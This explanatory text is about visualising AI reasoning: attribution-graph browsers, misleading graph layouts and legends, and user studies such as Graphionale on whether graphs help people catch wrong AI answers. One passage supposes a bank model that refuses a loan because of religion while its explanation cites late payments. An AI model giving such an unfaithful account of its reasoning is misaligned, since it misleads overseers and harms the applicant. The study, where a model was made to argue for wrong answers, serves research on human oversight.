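To explore the Dallas graph, a user could click on "Austin" at the top, choose a Texas feature from its inputs, and look at that feature's inputs to find the Dallas features. The user can pin these nodes to add them to the subgraph, then group and label them. The finished subgraph might have five boxes, taken from several hundred nodes.

The user chose each of those boxes. The browser makes strong connections the easiest to follow, so a user can miss an important weak one, like the path from the reward-model bias to "Chocolate" in the soup example. A graph's web address stores the pinned nodes and groups, so a colleague who opens the link starts from the same selection.

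Labels can mislead as well. The browser shows automatic labels when the user points at a feature. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a feature that an older labelling method described as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the words that a feature promotes, labelled it "cities". Lin warns that automatic labelling often fails, and users can't tell from a label's appearance whether it is wrong.

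Neuronpedia lets users test their subgraph on the same page by changing the strength of nodes and supernodes and seeing how the model responds. *CLT-Forge* has a simpler browser with a similar function, where users can also draw their own edges between groups. These edges are hypotheses until somebody tests them, so they should look different from measured ones.

### What position, width and colour wrongly suggest

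A force-directed layout treats nodes as objects that push one another apart and edges as springs that pull connected nodes together. A node with edges to several groups may therefore end up in the middle, whether or not it affected the answer. People often assume that a node in the middle is important and that nodes close together are related.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* uses this kind of layout for tokens, and stronger attention between two tokens pulls them closer together. The software sets each token's colour separately, by reducing its activations to three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Two tokens can therefore be close together without having similar activations, and tokens of the same colour can still differ in ways that the three numbers leave out.

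Maps of features have a related problem, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. Yan and colleagues found that the map distorted the distance between two features about music albums, which were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space. Their tool adds a graph that groups nearby features before drawing them and joins two groups if they share a feature. This preserves more of the original structure, but the edges still represent similarity, not influence.

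Even the direction of an arrow can mislead readers. The arrows in Omar's provenance graph point from later steps to earlier ones, so someone used to cause-and-effect diagrams could conclude that the payment caused the approval.

Thick lines look certain, although width usually represents the size of an effect. The shop estimated that its refund policy had an effect of 0.85, based on 20 runs with each version. Suppose it had run each version only twice, and the assistant had recommended a refund both times with version 7 and neither time with version 8. The estimate would have been 1.0, so the line would have been thicker even though the evidence was much weaker.

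Colours have associations, so a reader who doesn't know BAGEL's colour code could easily take a red edge for a warning or a negative effect. Shapes have fewer associations. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, for example, uses triangles for attention nodes and circles for transcoder features.

### What a legend should include

At a minimum, a legend should give the source of the edges, the threshold, the share of influence that the drawing omits, and the uncertainty. For the filtered graph of Maria's refusal, it could read:

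| Item | Legend |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the edges | Estimated direct influence between features in the bank's model. Arrows point towards the refusal. A language model wrote the labels. |
| Threshold | Edges with a share below 0.05 are hidden. |
| Omitted share | Hidden edges carry 50% of the direct input to the refusal. |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has tested these edges by changing the model. |

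Readers would see from the third line that half of the explanation is missing. A count of hidden edges would be less useful, because a thousand edges might carry almost no influence, while the 12 from the neighbourhood features carry nearly half of it.

Anyone publishing a graph should disclose its thresholds, because they are a matter of choice. Ameisen and colleagues call theirs arbitrary and say they set them by hand to balance keeping important paths against making the graph manageable. An example in Hanna and colleagues' paper prunes edges at 95% instead of 98%, and two people who choose different thresholds can get different graphs from the same prompt. Neuronpedia's file format can record the settings used to make a graph but does not require them.

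If a graph combines several sources, each edge needs a mark showing its type of source. Solid lines could represent logged events, dashed lines estimates, and dotted lines claims that the model made about itself. Where nobody has measured the uncertainty, the builder should state this in the legend, because readers otherwise tend to take a sharp line for an established fact. The omitted share can only cover what the builder measured, so a graph of Omar's refund that lacked the unlogged note about his complaints could still show an omitted share of 0%.

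## Whether graphs help people judge AI answers

Even a graph with a good legend may not help people decide whether the AI is right. Testing this requires an experiment in which some people see a graph, others see text, and everyone accepts or rejects the AI's answers. Such experiments measure trust calibration, which is how reliably people accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

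*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 204 people. Graphs helped them catch the AI's mistakes on verbal puzzles but made their judgements worse on visual ones. For both kinds of puzzle, people gave higher ratings to the format that led to worse judgements.

### Argument maps with triples inside the nodes

The researchers began with a design study of ten people who used language models every day. Each participant read the explanations for two common-sense questions, first as text and then as a graph, and sketched improvements. Many nodes contained whole sentences, so using the graph felt like reading the text again. Some graphs were so large that people had to keep dragging them across the screen. Participants wanted keywords instead of sentences, colours to separate support from objections, and a layout that showed how each wrong option was ruled out. One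 participant suggested a limit of three or four levels with three to five nodes each.

The resulting prototype draws a rationale (a justification for an answer) as an argument map. The nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, and each edge is a support or an objection. Most nodes contain a triple, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty" in a puzzle about when someone could have visited a park. The map therefore has two levels, with edges between statements and relations between things inside each statement. Users can hover over a node to read the full sentence, and can open or close branches.

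The language model GPT-5.4 first turns a question and an answer into a map of full sentences, then shortens each sentence to a triple or a label of up to six words.

Two coders checked 180 of these graphs, 30 for each of six kinds of puzzle. In 120 of them, GPT-5.4 had argued for the right answer. In the other 60, the researchers had given it a randomly chosen wrong answer to argue for.

| Answer argued for | Problem | Graphs affected |
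| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Unnecessary steps | 15 of 120 |
| Right | Claims that nobody could check in the picture | 10 of 120 |
| Wrong | Missing evidence | 10 of 60 |
| Wrong | False or invented evidence | 26 of 60 |
| Wrong | Conclusions that don't follow | 30 of 60 |

Only five graphs had structural faults, and all five had too many edges. These counts come from the final prompts, which the researchers had revised to fix earlier problems, so new kinds of puzzle might produce more faults. The three problems in the wrong-answer graphs almost never appeared in the right-answer graphs. The experiment depended on this difference, because a careful reader could use it to tell wrong answers from right ones.

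### Four measures of trust

Each participant in the main experiment worked on 15 puzzles. For each puzzle, they gave an initial answer, read a rationale, and then gave a final answer. The rationale supported the right answer in ten puzzles and a wrong one in five.

The researchers scored the final answers in four ways. Suppose someone solves seven puzzles like this:

| Puzzle | Right answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer |
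| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | D |
| 4 | B | B | D |
| 5 | A | C | C |
| 6 | B | D | B |
| 7 | C | A | B |

The AI is right in the first four puzzles and wrong in the last three, which gives these scores:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate trust | Right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected | All puzzles | 5/7 = 71% |
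| Over-trust | Wrong answers accepted | Puzzles where the AI is wrong | 1/3 = 33% |
| Under-trust | Right answers rejected | Puzzles where the AI is right | 1/4 = 25% |
| Error correction | Wrong answers replaced with the right one | Puzzles where the AI is wrong | 1/3 = 33% |

Puzzle 7 counts towards appropriate trust but not error correction, because the person rejected a wrong answer and then chose another wrong one.

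A person's appropriate trust score can be fairly high even if they check nothing. Someone who accepted every answer in the experiment would score 10/15, or 67%, and only their over-trust score of 100% would show the lack of checking.

An AI answer counted as "accepted" whenever the person's final answer matched it, so someone who ignored the rationale and solved the puzzle alone would count as accepting a right answer. The scores therefore reflect ability as well as trust. This doesn't undermine the comparison between formats, because random assignment should spread skilled puzzle-solvers evenly across the groups.

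### Better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones

The researchers randomly assigned people to verbal or visual puzzles and to graphs or text, with 46 to 57 people in each of the four groups. The verbal puzzles included working out when someone was free from a list of their activities, and keeping track of seven objects as people swapped them. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing.

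The table gives the change in percentage points when people saw a graph instead of text:

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −16.5 |
| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's regression coefficients, and the paper doesn't report any of them as significant. In Wang and colleagues' coding, the gap between the two columns is four times the interaction coefficient. For appropriate trust, that is $4 \times 0.049 = 0.196$, or 19.6 points. The visual figure is −16.5, so the verbal one must be about +3.

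On verbal puzzles, the graph mainly helped people deal with wrong answers. Error correction rose almost as much as over-trust fell, which suggests that people who avoided the AI's mistake usually found the right answer, and that the graph did more than make them suspicious. Appropriate trust hardly changed because the AI was right in two-thirds of the puzzles, and the graph didn't help with those.

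The benefit was clearest on hard verbal puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2 (p = 0.002 for both). The evidence for effects on verbal puzzles overall is weaker, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.040 across four measures.

The paper reports no benefit on easy puzzles, but this estimate is very imprecise because each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale. If the overall figures are plain averages of the easy and hard results, as is usual for this kind of estimate, over-trust fell by about 9 points on easy puzzles too. The results are therefore only weak evidence that graphs didn't help on easy puzzles, though they are good evidence that graphs helped on hard verbal ones.

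On visual puzzles, the graph did harm at both levels of difficulty.

### Ratings that point the other way

After the puzzles, participants rated the explanations on seven-point scales. On verbal puzzles, people who had used graphs were 0.76 points less satisfied than those who had read text, and rated usability 0.72 points lower. On visual puzzles, graph users were 0.74 points more satisfied and 0.99 points more engaged than text readers. Graph users reported a higher mental workload on both kinds of puzzle.

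These are differences between groups, since nobody used both formats. They still show the risk of choosing an explanation format based on user satisfaction. A company that did so would give people text for the verbal puzzles and graphs for the visual ones, when the opposite pairing was better for catching errors.

Participants may have rated graphs lower on the verbal puzzles partly because the graphs made the AI's mistakes obvious. In their comments, 22.8% of those who used graphs for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was correct, compared with 5.9% for visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after finding a single error.

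The researchers also used four questions to measure need for cognition, the extent to which people enjoy effortful thinking. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among people who scored above the median on this measure, but made no reliable difference among the rest. In the full analysis, people with a higher need for cognition showed a larger fall in over-trust with graphs, but also a larger rise in under-trust. Their appropriate trust did not improve significantly more than other people's. For this group, the graphs may have encouraged general doubt as well as better checking.

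### What the comparison isolates

Both formats came from the same argument map. The text version contained the full sentences from the nodes, arranged under headings and bullet points like a typical chatbot answer. A difference between the groups therefore can't be due to one group seeing better arguments. It could still be due to the graph's arrangement of nodes and edges, its shortened wording, or the need to hover and click.

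GPT-5.4 received each answer in advance, including the wrong ones, and wrote an argument for it, so neither format explained how a model had reached its answer. The experiment tests how presentation affects people's ability to find flaws in an argument, but does not test whether the argument is faithful to a model's reasoning.

This limits what we can conclude from the result about a case like Maria's. If the bank's model refused her because of her religion but its explanation listed her late payments, a clearer layout could make a loan officer more confident in that false explanation.

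Conversely, an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful at all, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted words and punctuation.

The share of wrong answers also matters. A third of the rationales argued for a wrong answer, and people who rarely see mistakes may check less carefully, whatever the format.

### Recommendations that people liked as graphs

An earlier study also found a gap between what people liked and what seemed to help them. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) first interviewed 12 people about a graph that linked readers to the books they had read. Most were more interested in details about the books, such as genre and author, than in other readers, so the researchers redrew the graph with books as nodes, colours for their characteristics, and edges between books with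 readers in common.

The researchers then showed 66 people three explanations of the same book recommendation: the new graph, a sentence, and a chart made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. Of these people, 29 (44%) ranked the graph first, more than any other format but not the majority that the paper claims. However, the sentence scored significantly higher than the graph on what they call objective understanding.

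That name overstates what was measured, because participants rated how far they agreed with three statements about the recommender rather than taking a test with right and wrong answers. One statement was that it had suggested the book because it resembled their earlier choices. The sentence they were given stated this reason, so their agreement may show only that they had read it.

Delarue and colleagues also write that text was more usable than the graph, but the difference was significant only among the most expert participants, who described themselves as really familiar with AI. Their study provides stronger evidence that participants preferred graphs than that text was more usable.

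Many smaller studies also measure preference. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), 30 students compared single recommendation paths with small graphs that summarised several paths, and preferred the summaries about 79% of the time. The study did not test whether the summaries helped the students spot a bad recommendation.

### Checking arithmetic and long chains of thought

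Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested people's ability to find errors. They gave 125 students ten worked solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified |
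| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The graph did significantly better than plain text, but not significantly better than the other two interactive formats. All three interactive formats had a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the solution. These features may account for much of the improvement over plain text, and the study can't show how much the nodes and edges contributed.

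Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than the average student in any group. That student would have no over-trust but 100% under-trust, in the terms of the Graphionale experiment. The scores for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because marking every solution as wrong doesn't show where the mistake is. Students with the graph also took slightly less time, 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for plain text, but the difference wasn't significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

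These solutions had only four to seven steps, but real chains of thought can run to thousands of words. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of displaying longer ones: a node-link diagram, nested blocks and a timeline. They dropped the node-link diagram after a pilot with four experts, because readers had to follow crossing lines and search around the screen, with no advantage over reading in a clear order.

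In the main study, 18 people used the raw text and the other two displays, blocks and a timeline. The displays helped them describe the model's strategy, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the displays to the raw text. But the displays didn't help them judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen people judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Scores with the raw text left almost no room for improvement, so we can't tell from this study whether such displays would help on harder problems. The results do show that making the reasoning easier to follow doesn't necessarily help people judge the answer.

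### Experts judging drug predictions

The participants in the experiments so far were students, researchers or members of the public. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) instead worked with people who might use such explanations in their jobs. Their model, TxGNN, uses a knowledge graph of 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs to predict whether an existing drug could treat a disease. It explains each prediction with paths from the drug to the disease.

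These paths have better support than most in this field. An algorithm gives every edge an importance score between 0 and 1. When the researchers kept only the edges that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the graph, the model's accuracy (measured by AUPRC, for which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. The selected edges therefore contain most of the information the model uses, at least on average. This makes the display more like a graph of model internals than an argument map, although its nodes are medical facts and not features of the network.

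Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. They were more accurate and more confident with the paths than without an explanation, but they took longer. The results are encouraging, but a pilot with 12 people is too small to establish much. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time, and more confidence helps only if it doesn't extend to the four wrong predictions. No group received the same medical facts as text, so the improvement could have come entirely from the facts rather than the graph.

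In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two life-science graduates rated their satisfaction with ten explanations from each of two path-finding methods and favoured the same method every time. Satisfaction ratings are useful for improving a design but don't test anyone's decisions.

None of these experiments gave people an attribution graph of a language model's features. Such a graph has error nodes, hundreds of weak edges and labels that someone had to write, all of which could make it harder to use than a map of seven or eight statements.

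### Why the same kind of graph helped and harmed

Wang and colleagues explain their results with an older idea from psychology, that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. In a verbal puzzle, each conclusion depends on particular statements, and an edge shows that dependence. A visual puzzle requires people to compare shapes across a grid, but an argument map describes the shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes to check.

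This account is well supported. The effect of the graph differed significantly between the two kinds of puzzle on all four measures, and difficulty didn't explain the difference. The researchers had also suspected that graphs would help less on visual tasks, though not that they would do harm. The maths results fit too, since a graph of quantities and operations is structured much like a calculation. But the comparison used only one collection of verbal puzzles, one collection of visual puzzles and one style of graph. The two collections also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the result.

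Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation, because by itself it should have made the graph worse on both kinds of puzzle. It could still explain the higher workload, since most people have far more practice at reading text than argument maps. It could also have added to the harm on visual puzzles, in which case that harm should shrink with practice. Felder and colleagues suggest that novelty slowed their participants, since several explored the displays before starting the tasks. Comparing people's first week with a graph to their tenth would show how much of the effect lasts.

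Reading time can't explain the benefit on verbal puzzles, because people spent about as long with the graphs as with the text. It might explain some of the harm on visual puzzles, where they spent 28.2 seconds per puzzle with graphs and 36.7 with text. But people could also have spent less time on the graphs because they couldn't use them and gave up sooner. An experiment that kept every rationale on screen for the same time would help to separate these explanations.

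Wang and colleagues also suggest that on visual puzzles the graph gave people a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning more credible. The shorter times and higher ratings fit this explanation, but the trust scores fit it only partly. Extra credibility should have led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Instead, they rejected right answers 18.6 points more often, and the rise in over-trust wasn't significant. They seem to have become worse at telling good rationales from bad ones, rather than more trusting.

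The shortened wording may be a simpler cause. A text reader could see at once that the shapes on the left cycle through medium, small and large, whereas a graph reader might see only "M, S, L" and have to hover for the rest. Such a label is harder to check against a picture than against a sentence in a verbal puzzle. If so, putting full sentences in the nodes should remove much of the harm, though any mismatch between graphs and pictures would remain. Participants in both the graph and text groups instead wanted the explanation to highlight the relevant shapes in the puzzle itself.
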